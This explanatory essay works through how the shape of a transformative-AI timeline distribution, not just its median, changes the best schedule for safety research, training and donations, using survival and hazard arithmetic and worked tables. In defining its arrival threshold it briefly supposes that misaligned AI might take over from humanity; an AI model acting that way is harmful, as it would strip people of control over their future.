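# How the shape of the AI timeline distribution moves optimal safety research schedules

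## Timeline distributions and research schedules

An AI timeline distribution is the set of probabilities a person assigns to the possible dates when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, will first exist, including the possibility that it never will. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophes from such systems, need a view on this because most of their work has to produce results before the systems arrive. They also have to decide how much research to do now and how much time to spend recruiting, teaching and saving so that more research happens later. The right balance depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows.

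Public discussion usually reduces the distribution to a single year, often the median, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A planner needs more than that, because a change in the chance that arrival comes within two years, or that it takes half a century, can change the best schedule even if the median stays the same.

### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. The definition left much to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer version with three ways to qualify, which he still called "far from precise". AI would qualify if it could do everything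 that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. The third way is for an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to be the main driver of the transition itself.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Karnofsky was writing, later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had often heard of a "4th industrial revolution" and pictured a much smaller change. Open Philanthropy also noted that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, long before most of them had happened, and that the effects of AI could likewise become locked in before they are visible. A forecaster who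 dates arrival to when the effects are locked in will name an earlier year than one who dates it to when they become visible.

Definitions of transformative AI also differ in how much change they require. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI causes practically irreversible change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. "Transformative" AI does so across most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI causes change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition belongs at the top level, so someone who means the middle level could give a much earlier date without disagreeing with him about AI.

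The most useful threshold for planning safety research is probably the one the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), which is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Such AI might, for instance, be able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or it might have doubled the pace of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, and the upheaval is likely to disrupt plans that mature afterwards. The arrival date is the year in which such AI first exists.

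Even this threshold is vague. Ord compares forecasters to hikers who see a cloud on a mountain. They can sensibly prepare for it from below, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. Something like this happened in September 2026 with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. This vagueness matters little for a forecast that spreads over decades, but it matters more for a claim about the next two or three years, because people can disagree by that long about when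 the threshold was crossed.

### Reading a distribution

The vocabulary comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as a relapse. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard terms for cancer studies. Doctors estimate their curves from many patients, whereas transformative AI arrives once, so a timeline distribution records one person's judgement, but the arithmetic is the same. Here is an invented distribution over ten years, with one extra row for everything later.

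| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year | Survival probability at the end of that year | Hazard rate for that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 96% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 88% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% | 74% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 13% | 39% | 61% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 50% | 50% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 8% | 58% | 42% | 16.0% |
| 7 | 6% | 64% | 36% | 14.3% |
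| 8 | 5% | 69% | 31% | 13.9% |
| 9 | 4% | 73% | 27% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 3% | 76% | 24% | 11.1% |
| Later or never | 24% | – | – | – |

The density is the probability per unit of time, here per year. It peaks at 14% in year 3, which makes year 3 the most likely arrival date, although 86% of the probability lies elsewhere. Adding the yearly probabilities from the top of the table gives a running total, and the median is the point where that total reaches 50%, at the end of year 5. Other percentiles work the same way. The 10th percentile falls in year 2, when the total passes 10%. The 75th falls in year 10, and the 90th falls beyond the end of the table. Forecasters often call the span from the 10th to the 90th percentile an "80% interval".

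Survival probability is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by a given date. The cumulative probability of arrival within three years is 26%, so the survival probability at that point is 74%.

The hazard rate is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. It equals that year's probability divided by the survival probability at the end of the previous year, which gives 13/74, or 17.6%, for year 4 and 11/61, or 18.0%, for year 5. Seen from the start, arrival is less likely in year 5 than in year 4, but someone who reaches the beginning of year 5 without transformative AI faces a slightly higher chance of arrival in the next twelve months than they did a year earlier. Clark and colleagues note that survival and hazard carry the same information, because each determines the other. For example, the chances of getting through each of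 the first three years are 0.960, 0.917 and 0.841, and their product is the 74% in the survival column.

Near-term mass is the total probability of arrival within the next few years; for three years it is 26% here. The right tail is the probability of arrival far later than the median, such as the 24% beyond year 10. The table doesn't show how far out that 24% extends, and the average arrival date depends heavily on this. The average would be a little after year 7 if the whole 24% sat at year 15, and year 18 if it all sat at year 60. The median would be year 5 in both cases. Medical researchers seldom use the average because their data have a similar skew, with many early events and relatively few late ones.

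### Direct work and capacity-building

Direct work lowers risk as soon as someone does it. For example, a researcher might spend this month testing current models for deceptive behaviour and send the results to the developer, who can immediately start fixing any flaws the tests find.

Capacity-building uses time or money now so that more direct work can happen later. Suppose the same researcher spends the next five years training students instead. She may produce few results of her own, but afterwards five or ten people can run tests instead of one. Saving money and founding an institute are also capacity-building. Ord's Forethought essay lists projects that take years to produce benefits, including earning a doctorate, starting a new research field and rising through the ranks of government.

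A research schedule sets how much of each kind of work to do each year. Front-loading means doing more of the direct work early than an even spread would. For example, if ten person-years of testing are spread evenly over ten years, five fall in the first half. A schedule that puts seven in the first half is front-loaded.

Transformative AI could arrive before the students in the training plan are ready. The invented distribution gives a five-year survival probability of 50%, so the chance of this is also 50%. Ord does a similar calculation for writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In the interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its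 expected value, but says an impact 10 or 100 times greater would easily make up for it.

That reply works only for projects with such large multipliers, and the calculation leaves out what the researcher could have done in the meantime. Ord concedes part of this in the Forethought essay, where he says he expects safety and governance work to be more neglected now than later. This makes direct work today worth more, in some cases by enough to outweigh the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

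### Five effects of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He described five effects.

Nearsightedness favors doing direct work later, because people see distant threats poorly and can easily misdirect early research. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learns that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem did, or that mainstream researchers were going to do the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

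Course setting, by contrast, is most valuable early. If a community is training specialists for one risk when it needs generalists, the mistake does more harm each year, so finding and correcting it is worth most at the start. Self-improvement also belongs early, because a skill acquired sooner is in use for longer. Ord counts only lasting gains with low upkeep here: a degree, better time management, political influence, or a change that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

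Growth has the largest estimated effect. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour faster, and Ord suggests that one early hour of movement-building could well yield a hundred hours of later work. Recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and he warns that a movement that expands too fast may lose its values or fall apart. Within those limits, growth favours building capacity early.

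Serial depth is the need to do some steps in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. If safety research involves a long chain of such steps, adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Of the five effects, this is the only one that favours doing direct research earlier, and the one Ord was least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

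Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed for some early research because he thought it would help set the course, give the field academic credibility and keep the movement from becoming too abstract to survive. But his argument relied on the danger seeming far away. Expert surveys at the time gave medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years to prepare.

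### Same median, different schedule

Readers objected to that step soon after Ord posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter supposed that AI risk might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, with most safety research happening after year 20. Someone working today would then contribute a much larger share of the total effort if the risk arrived in 10 years.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this into an argument about uncertainty. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many more will have the chance to work on AI that arrives late. Extra work on a problem usually achieves less as the total grows, so an hour spent on the neglected early case should achieve more if AI does arrive soon. Nearsightedness also favours working on the early case, since researchers can see it more clearly.

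To estimate the sizes roughly, Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guess made arrival within 20 years only about a fifth as likely as arrival 20 to 70 years out, but extra direct work on the early case was still about three times as valuable. When he counted only the growth that present work would set off, work on the later case was about 50% more valuable. The guesses varied so much that swapping one colleague's for another's could reverse the answer, and Cotton-Barratt drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more attention to early arrival. The numbers are too uncertain to settle a schedule, but the structure of the argument is sounder. It depends on how much probability lies at the early end, which a median arrival date does not show.

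Trevor Levin, writing on the blog Multiplier in 2026, shows the same effect on a smaller scale with a two-year master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more effective. If AI is assumed to arrive at the median date, seven years away, the five improved years after the degree equal seven ordinary ones. The degree is slightly better when the probability is spread over a range of dates.

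Suppose Anna holds the distribution in the invented table, while Ben gives each of the next ten years a 10% chance and expects nothing later. Both have a median at the end of year 5, so both see a 50% chance that a five-year training programme finishes in time. But Ben puts 20% on the first two years, compared with Anna's 12%, so he has more reason to want models tested now.

They also expect different amounts of work from the students. Ben thinks transformative AI will arrive by year 10 at the latest, so he can expect each student to start an average of 1.5 working years before then. Anna can expect about 1.9 from years 6 to 10 alone, plus whatever the 24% in her right tail adds. If AI arrived at the end of year 30 in those cases, the tail would add nearly five more years. If a year of a student's work is worth the same whenever it happens, Anna has good reason to put more into training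 than Ben does, and neither is making a mistake. The question is which features of a distribution, apart from its median, should change a schedule, and by how much.

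## How a timing model reads a timeline distribution

A unit of direct work done at a future date s, such as a month spent testing models for deceptive behaviour, achieves nothing if transformative AI has already arrived by then. If it arrives later, at date t, the benefit depends on how much an extra month of research helps in that case and how much of the work still applies. A timing model uses estimates of both to average the benefit over all possible arrival dates.

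### The value of one unit of work

Written out, the average is:

value of work done at s = sum, over all dates t after s, of p(t) × m(t) × r(t − s)

Here p(t) is today's estimate of the probability that transformative AI arrives at t, taken directly from the timeline distribution. m(t) is how much one more unit of fully relevant work would lower the risk if AI arrived at t, and r(t − s) is the share of the work that is still relevant after a gap of t − s years.

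Cotton-Barratt used a version of this with only two arrival periods, "soon" and "later". Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, so he assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total. His colleagues' median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, the source of his threefold advantage for the early case. Guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and changing that ratio alone moves the result from about 0.5 to about 10.

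The simplest version of the model makes the strong assumptions that extra work helps equally whatever the arrival date (m(t) is constant) and that work never goes stale (r is always 1). The sum then reduces to the probability of arrival after s, which is the survival probability at s. In the invented distribution, work done at the end of year 3 is worth 74% as much as the same work today, and at the end of year 5, 50% as much. Ord uses this version in *Broad Timelines* when he treats a five-year book project as keeping 80% of its value.

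The same arithmetic gives the cost of starting late. If a plan takes a fixed time to finish, starting it later loses the probability that AI arrives between the earlier and the later finishing date. *The benefit of intervening sooner* works through a very slow plan, in which people first find a way to raise human intelligence and the resulting researchers then solve alignment. The second part takes at least 20 years, plus ten stages that average two years each. With a 5% chance of AI catastrophe every year, starting in 10 years instead of 15 cuts the total risk by 1.8 percentage points. With a 3% chance every year, the same head start cuts it by 3.1 points. The head start is worth more in the second case because a plan that needs about 40 years has a better chance of finishing at all. (Both figures assume that catastrophe is certain without the plan, so they are upper limits.)

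Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that safety research loses relevance at about 3% a year, a half-life of 23 years, and that influence over AI developers has a half-life of less than three years. If everyone knew the arrival date, either kind of decay would be a reason to wait, since later work would have less time to go stale. Such decay could make early research worth less than a tenth as much as later research, which Ord thought plausible in his essay for the Global Priorities Project.

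With a constant hazard rate, however, that reason disappears. If the hazard is h and work decays at rate d, the value of work done at s is the survival probability multiplied by h/(h + d). For a hazard of 10% a year that factor is 77% for research and 29% for influence, but it is the same whether the work happens today or in ten years. The expected wait from any date is equally long, so postponing the work does not bring it closer to the time when it matters. Decay favours delay only if arrival gets closer, in expectation, as the years pass. (Researchers may also learn from experience however far away arrival is. That makes later work more productive, and the model can treat it as a form of growth.)

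### Rule one, for work that starts after a delay

Suppose a researcher can do one unit of direct work a year from now on, or can train for L years and then do k units a year. In the simplest version of the model, each year's work counts in proportion to the survival probability at that time. The value of starting now is therefore the area under the whole survival curve, which also equals the average time until arrival. The value of training first is k times the part of that area that lies after year L. Training pays if

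k > (area under the whole survival curve) ÷ (area after year L)

The right-hand side is the break-even multiplier. It is always above 1 because the trainee gives up L years of work.

With a constant hazard h, the survival probability at s is e^(−hs), the whole area is 1/h, and the area after year L is e^(−hL)/h. Dividing the whole area by the area after year L gives e^(hL). This is because someone who finishes training before AI arrives has the same expected time left as someone starting today, so k only has to offset the chance that AI arrives during training.

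Two years of training that raise output by 40% therefore pay only if e^(2h) is below 1.4. This requires h to be below about 17% a year. The median under a constant hazard is 0.693/h, so the researcher's median has to be more than about 4.1 years away. (The h in these formulas applies continuously. A rate of 17% a year means a chance of about 15.5% over any twelve months.)

| Hazard rate | Median arrival | Break-even multiplier, 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
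|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 10% a year | 6.9 years | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 1.49 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 30% a year | 2.3 years | 1.82 | 4.48 | 20.1 |

The table supports Ord's reply about projects with very large payoffs. A five-year project that multiplies someone's impact by ten is worth starting at any hazard below 46% a year, which corresponds to a median of only 18 months. For such projects, the estimate of k is probably a bigger source of error than the timeline. Whether a degree that adds 40% is worth starting depends on the timeline.

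Rule one also reproduces the tie in Levin's master's degree example on Multiplier, since the ratio of the areas is 7/5, or 1.4. A constant hazard with the same seven-year median lowers the break-even multiplier to 1.22, which makes the degree look clearly worthwhile, but this assumes that the degree keeps its benefits until AI arrives, even if that takes 50 years. Levin assumed that the degree stops mattering after ten years, by which time the rest of a person's record counts for more. With that limit, the break-even multiplier returns to 1.40, and the median needed for the degree to break even rises from 4.1 years to seven.

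Most real decisions need a limit of this kind, because careers end and because anyone who thinks AI may never arrive has a survival curve with infinite area under it. For them, the ratio in rule one is undefined until they choose a final date.

### Rule two, for resources that grow

A stock of money or people can grow while none of it is used for direct work. Suppose it grows at rate g and its owner will use all of it at one date s. By then each original unit has become e^(gs) units, and the chance that they are still useful is the survival probability at s. The value of each original unit is e^(gs) times that probability.

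Waiting slightly longer raises this value at rate g and lowers it at the hazard rate, so the net effect is positive as long as the hazard rate is below g. A donor whose investments earn 5% a year should keep the money invested while the hazard rate is 3% and spend it once the hazard rate is 10%.

Forecasts have shifted by roughly the difference between those two hazards. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* converted a 2020 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, into a constant hazard of 3% a year, which is below ordinary investment returns. Someone with a seven-year median and a constant hazard faces about 10% a year, well above ordinary returns.

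AI's arrival is one way saved resources can lose their use, and the other ways also count against saving. The essay estimates that long-lived institutions fail or abandon their original values at about 0.5% a year. Surveys suggested that around 10% of individuals a year stop giving in the effective altruism movement, which promotes evidence-based giving and funds much of AI safety. For someone who plans to donate later, a change of heart could be a bigger risk than early AI, unless the money is already in a fund that can only go to charity.

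The growth rate is at least as hard to estimate as the hazard. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a donor with such a fund assumes a real return of 5%. A reader objected that, given the past returns of funds betting on AI, it was reasonable to expect 50% to 100% a year. The reader added that AI, robotics and semiconductors make up about 3% of the world's capital and could come to make up most of it, a gain of perhaps thirtyfold over a decade, or about 40% a year. The donor replied that other investors can see those past returns too, and that stocks which do very well for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards. The donor's reading of the evidence is stronger, but the choice of rate matters a great deal. With a seven-year median, following rule two means spending now if the return is 5% and keeping everything invested if it is 40%.

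Estimates of how fast the AI safety community's own resources grow are unreliable for similar reasons. Cook and Corlouer calculated that money in the effective altruism movement had grown 21% a year since 2015. More than half of their 2022 total was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which he lost the following month when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives roughly 7% a year.

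The field's labour may grow faster than its money, at least for a while. In the comments on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a reader asked how the essay's spending model would apply to labour. Its author assumed a 20% annual return on capacity-building, a 2050 median, and a field with 1% of the labour it would eventually need. With these inputs, the optimal schedule was capacity-building alone until 2050. This fits rule two, since a median that far away usually keeps the hazard well below 20%. The growth rate is the weak point, because a field growing 20% a year would be 237 times as large after 30 years, and recruitment is likely to slow long before then.

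Rule two compares spending now only with spending slightly later, so it can miss the benefit of a much longer wait. If the hazard always stays below g, following the rule means never spending.

### Why neither rule contains the median

Rule one depends on areas under the survival curve, and rule two depends on the hazard rate at the time of the decision. Neither uses the point where the curve crosses 50%.

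The worked examples could still quote medians because a constant hazard has only one parameter, h, which determines the median, the chance of arrival next year and the length of the right tail. In other distributions, these can vary separately. In the invented distribution, the median is year 5 whether the last 24% of the probability sits at year 15 or year 60, but the break-even multiplier for a five-year delay is 2.4 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

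Rule two can give the same answer even when the median changes a lot. Suppose a forecaster moves her median from 8 years to 15 but still sees a 4% chance of arrival in the coming year. If her money earns 6%, holding it for another year was the better choice before the change and still is. The new forecast affects how long she should expect to keep holding it, but she can decide that later.

### What diminishing returns change

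Both rules give all-or-nothing answers because the simplest version of the model assumes that the hundredth month of testing in a year achieves as much as the first. If training is worthwhile for one researcher, it is worthwhile for everyone like her, and if one dollar is better spent later, so is the whole budget.

In practice it probably achieves less, since the best projects and the best people go first. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only 23%, and that doubling spending on influence raises its yearly growth by 15%. A planner who spends everything in one year gets little from the last dollar, and could gain by moving it to a year with almost no spending. In the best schedule no such move helps, so the last dollar spent achieves the same in every year, after allowing for growth and the chance that AI has already arrived.

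The economist Frank Ramsey solved a problem of this form in 1928, and *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies his solution to donors. It counts the chance that AI makes money useless as part of the discount rate, the rate at which future spending loses value. If arrival is the only such risk and the hazard is constant, the results are:

yearly change in spending = (g − h) ÷ η

share of remaining resources to spend each year = (gη − g + h) ÷ η

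The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. At 0 they do not diminish, and at 1 each doubling of spending adds the same amount. Cook and Corlouer's guess for research corresponds to 0.7. With that value and a hazard of 10% a year, the answers change as follows.

| Growth of unspent resources | Constant returns | Diminishing returns (η = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Spend everything now | Spend 12% of what remains each year; spending falls 7% a year |
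| 10% a year | Timing makes no difference | Spend 10% each year; spending stays level |
| 20% a year | Hold everything | Spend 6% each year; spending rises 14% a year |

The difference between the growth rate and the hazard rate now sets the slope of the schedule. Spending tilts towards the present if the hazard rate is higher than the growth rate, and towards later years if it is lower. If η is 1, the share of the remaining money to spend each year equals the hazard rate, whatever the growth rate is. A donor with a constant hazard rate and a seven-year median would then give away about 10% of the remaining money each year, and one with a 14-year median about 5%.

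Diminishing returns do not settle the argument about AI funds that earn 50%, because resources in the table's example are still worth holding indefinitely if they grow by more than 33% a year.

Rule one becomes less strict in a similar way. If every safety researcher left to train, nobody would be testing current models, and the first to stay behind could achieve an unusual amount. Each additional trainee makes present work scarcer and raises the multiplier the next one needs to justify training. A field that follows the rule should therefore end up with some people training and others working, in proportions that shift with the timeline.

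The spending model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* changed in much the same way. In an early draft, money had value only through its effect on safety, and under some conditions the model spent the entire budget at a single point. In the final version, any money left after AI arrives safely also had value, with diminishing returns. The recommended spending rate was then at most about 5% a year, even when the median arrival date for AI was only ten years away.

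*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* spreads spending with a simpler rule that ignores growth. A donor who knew that AI would arrive in five years would give 20% of the original fund each year, and one who knew it would arrive in ten would give 10%. If both are equally likely, half the fund follows each plan, so the donor gives 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. The only justification for spreading the money evenly is that the donor is unsure whether early gifts, which can compound, do more good than later, better-informed ones. The rule works for any distribution, though, and it produces different schedules for the two forecasters who share a five-year median. In the first year, Ben would give 29% of his money, and Anna, with her right tail placed at year 30, would give 22%.

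## Five distributions with the same median

Anna's and Ben's forecasts differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the distribution's shape. A cleaner comparison fixes the median at eight years and changes only the shape. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that there is too little evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. There is even less evidence for choosing one shape over another, so it helps to know which decisions depend on that choice.

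The eight-year median is only an illustration, and some recent forecasts are far shorter. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody acts to slow development. The results carry over to other medians if every length of time scales in proportion. With a median of 16 months, a sixth of eight years, the figures below for a five-year delay would apply to a ten-month delay. All the numbers for the five examples are new calculations, not published results.

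### The five forms

An exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so the chance of arrival stays at 8.7% a year no matter how long the wait has been. It would suit someone who thinks transformative AI needs one unpredictable breakthrough.

The uniform distribution gives each of the next 16 years the same probability, and later years none. Its hazard rises from 6.3% today to 12.5% at year 8 and 50% at year 14, because each year's fixed probability is a growing share of the probability that remains. Few people could hold this belief to the end, since anyone who reached year 15 without transformative AI would have to be certain that it would arrive within twelve months.

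The lognormal distribution is symmetric in ratios around its median, so arrival after year 16 (twice the median) is as likely as arrival before year 4 (half of it). The log standard deviation, which sets the width, is 1 here, so about two-thirds of the probability falls between 2.9 and 21.7 years. The hazard starts near zero, peaks at about 10.5% around year 5 and declines to 7.3% by year 20.

The heavy-tailed distribution is a Pareto distribution shifted to start today, with a survival probability of 8/(8 + t) after t years. The hazard is 1/(8 + t), which falls from 12.5% now to 7.7% at year 5 and 3.6% at year 20.

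Uncertainty about the rate can produce a falling hazard, even for a technology that is making progress. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains a framework by Tom Davidson in which each calendar year is one attempt at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true hazard is either 2% or 30% a year, with equal probability. Her hazard today is the average, 16%. After five years without AGI, she would find the 30% rate much less likely, and her hazard would drop to 7.5%. The heavy-tailed example results if the unknown rate can take any value, with an average of 12.5% and higher values steadily less likely.

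The two-peaked distribution puts half its probability evenly between years 1 and 5 and the other half evenly between years 11 and 31. Someone might hold it if they think current methods will either succeed soon or stall. The hazard is zero for the first year, jumps to 12.5%, climbs to 25% by year 5 and then drops to zero for six years. It restarts at 5% in year 11 and rises from there. (Strictly, any date between years 5 and 11 is a median of this distribution. Year 8 is the middle of the gap.)

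| Form | Survival at 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77% | 65% | 42% | 18% | 7% | 1.2 to 27 years |
| Uniform | 81% | 69% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 1.6 to 14 years |
| Lognormal | 84% | 68% | 41% | 18% | 9% | 2.2 to 29 years |
| Heavy-tailed | 73% | 62% | 44% | 29% | 21% | 0.9 to 72 years |
| Two-peaked | 75% | 50% | 50% | 28% | 2.5% | 1.8 to 27 years |

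The constant-hazard, lognormal and two-peaked forms have the same median and almost the same 80% interval, so readers given only those figures couldn't tell them apart. Yet the lognormal gives a 31% chance of arrival between years 5 and 11, while the two-peaked form gives zero. The chance of arrival in the coming year also varies, from zero for the two-peaked form and 2% for the lognormal to 11% for the heavy-tailed form. People who fit a standard curve to their median may be choosing this one-year chance without meaning to.

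### Training before working

Rule one compares the working time a person can expect before AI arrives, with and without a delay for training. The calculations below stop at year 30, roughly the length of a career.

The uniform distribution is the easiest to work through. Someone who starts now can expect eight years of work. Someone who trains for five years first has an 11 in 16 chance of finishing in time, and would then have 5.5 years of work on average, so their expected working time is 3.8 years. Dividing 8 by 3.8 gives a break-even multiplier of 2.1. The same method works for the other distributions, but the calculations are longer.

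| Form | Break-even multiplier, 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.67 |
| Uniform | 1.31 | 2.12 | 7.11 |
| Lognormal | 1.21 | 1.65 | 2.73 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.17 | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| Two-peaked | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.18 |

A five-year programme that makes someone 1.8 times as productive is worthwhile under every distribution except the uniform, and so is a ten-year plan that triples productivity. A two-year degree that raises productivity by 40% is worthwhile under all five, provided its benefits last. The choice of distribution therefore matters little for short training but a good deal for long training, mostly because the uniform differs so much from the rest.

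Judging a five-year programme by its chance of finishing in time gives the wrong ranking here. That chance is highest under the uniform form, at 69%, but training looks worst there. It is lowest under the two-peaked form, at 50%, where training looks nearly its best.

This is because trainees give up about the same amount of expected work under all five forms, but the amount left after training varies. The first five years contain between 3.9 and 4.3 expected years of work. The remaining 25 contain 3.8 under the uniform form, 6.6 under a constant hazard, 6.7 under the lognormal, 8.0 under the two-peaked form and 8.6 under the heavy-tailed form. Under the two-peaked form, a trainee who gets past year 5 has at least six more years before AI arrives, and probably many more.

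The break-even multiplier also depends on the final date. If the benefits of training end after ten years, as Levin assumed for the master's degree, the multiplier for a five-year delay is between 2.5 and 2.6 under all five forms. The programme with the 1.8 multiplier then fails whichever form is right. Removing the final date lowers the break-even multiplier slightly for the constant hazard, to 1.54, and for the lognormal, to 1.49. For the heavy-tailed form, it keeps falling towards 1 as the horizon lengthens, which is one of several problems that a long right tail causes.

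### Holding resources that grow

Under rule two, the owner of a growing stock of money or people should hold it while the hazard rate is below the growth rate. A growth rate of 10% a year is a useful test because it is close to the hazard rates of all five distributions.

| Form | When the hazard first exceeds 10% | Value then of one unit held since today | Shortest longer wait that does better |
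|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Never | – | – |
| Uniform | Year 6 | 1.14 | None |
| Lognormal | Just after year 3 | 1.13 | Just over 11 years |
| Heavy-tailed | Today | 1.00 | Just over 4 years |
| Two-peaked | End of year 1 | 1.11 | 8 years |

Someone who applies the rule one step at a time would therefore spend immediately under the heavy-tailed distribution, after one year under the two-peaked, after three under the lognormal and after six under the uniform. Under a constant hazard of 8.7%, they would keep waiting. The timing differs widely, but the short waits bring only modest gains. Under the uniform distribution, spending everything today would return 1.00 per unit instead of 1.14, a loss of about 12%.

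The last column shows where the rule can mislead. Under three of the forms, the hazard exceeds 10% and later falls back below it, which makes waiting worthwhile again. The fall comes shortly before year 8 under the lognormal form and at year 2 under the heavy-tailed form. Under the two-peaked form, the best date is year 21, when each original unit is worth 2.0 after allowing for the chance that AI has already arrived. Under the constant-hazard, lognormal and heavy-tailed forms, the value is still rising at year 30.

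Planning on those long waits would be a mistake, because they depend on growth of 10% a year continuing for decades. By year 30 the stock would be 20 times its original size.

The form of the distribution also stops mattering when the growth rate is far from the hazard rates. At 5% growth a year, the best time to spend under all five forms is either today or shortly after the first year, among waits of up to 30 years. At 20%, holding for at least four years is best under all five. With an eight-year median, a donor with ordinary investments can therefore mostly ignore the form. It matters more to someone deciding how long to keep recruiting, if recruitment grows the field by about 10% a year.

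### A uniform distribution over a century

Some people express ignorance about AI by giving every year of the next hundred the same probability. This leads to schedules that delay much more work than the 16-year uniform does, mainly because the median moves from eight years to 50. The hazard starts at only 1% a year, and with a 30-year horizon the break-even multiplier for a five-year delay is about 1.24. A constant hazard with a 50-year median gives almost the same multiplier. At a median of eight years, the uniform gave 2.12 and the constant hazard gave 1.61. The uniform's distinctive feature is its fixed end date, which has little effect on a 30-year plan when it is a century away.

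### Averaging over schedules

In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (May 2026), Michael Dickens instead averages the even-spending schedules for all the possible arrival dates, as in the earlier example that led to spending 15% of the fund a year and then 5%.

Dickens ran the model on a lognormal and a Pareto distribution, both with a median of seven years. A Pareto distribution needs a minimum, which he set at three years, ruling out earlier arrival. With both distributions, the model's optimal schedule was to give around 20% of the original fund in the first year and less in each later year. He found the Pareto schedule more front-loaded than the lognormal one.

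The first-year share is the average of 1/T, where T is the number of years until arrival. An arrival within the first year counts as 1, since the whole fund is spent that year. Early dates raise this average more than late dates lower it. If the date is known to be seven years away, the donor gives 1/7 of the fund, or 14%. With equal chances of 3.5 and 14 years, the donor gives the average of 29% and 7%, which is 18%.

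For a lognormal, leaving aside the adjustment for first-year arrivals, the average is:

average of 1/T = e^(σ²/2) ÷ median

σ is the log standard deviation. With a seven-year median, the first-year share is 14% at σ = 0, 16% at σ = 0.5, 20% at σ = 0.8 and 24% at σ = 1. The adjustment lowers the last two to 19% and 22%. Dickens's result therefore fits a σ of about 0.8, which puts two-thirds of the probability between roughly 3 and 16 years. In this model, a donor who becomes less sure of the date without changing the median should give more this year.

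The Pareto result is harder to reproduce by hand. A median of seven years and a minimum of three fix the whole distribution, and the average of 1/T comes to 15%, well below 20%. The donor would give 15% in each of the first three years, or 45% in total, compared with 50% under a lognormal with σ = 0.8. The Pareto schedule is therefore less front-loaded than the lognormal one, whereas Dickens reports the opposite. Pareto giving does fall quickly afterwards, as he reports, and in this calculation it reaches an annual rate of about 6% by year 5.

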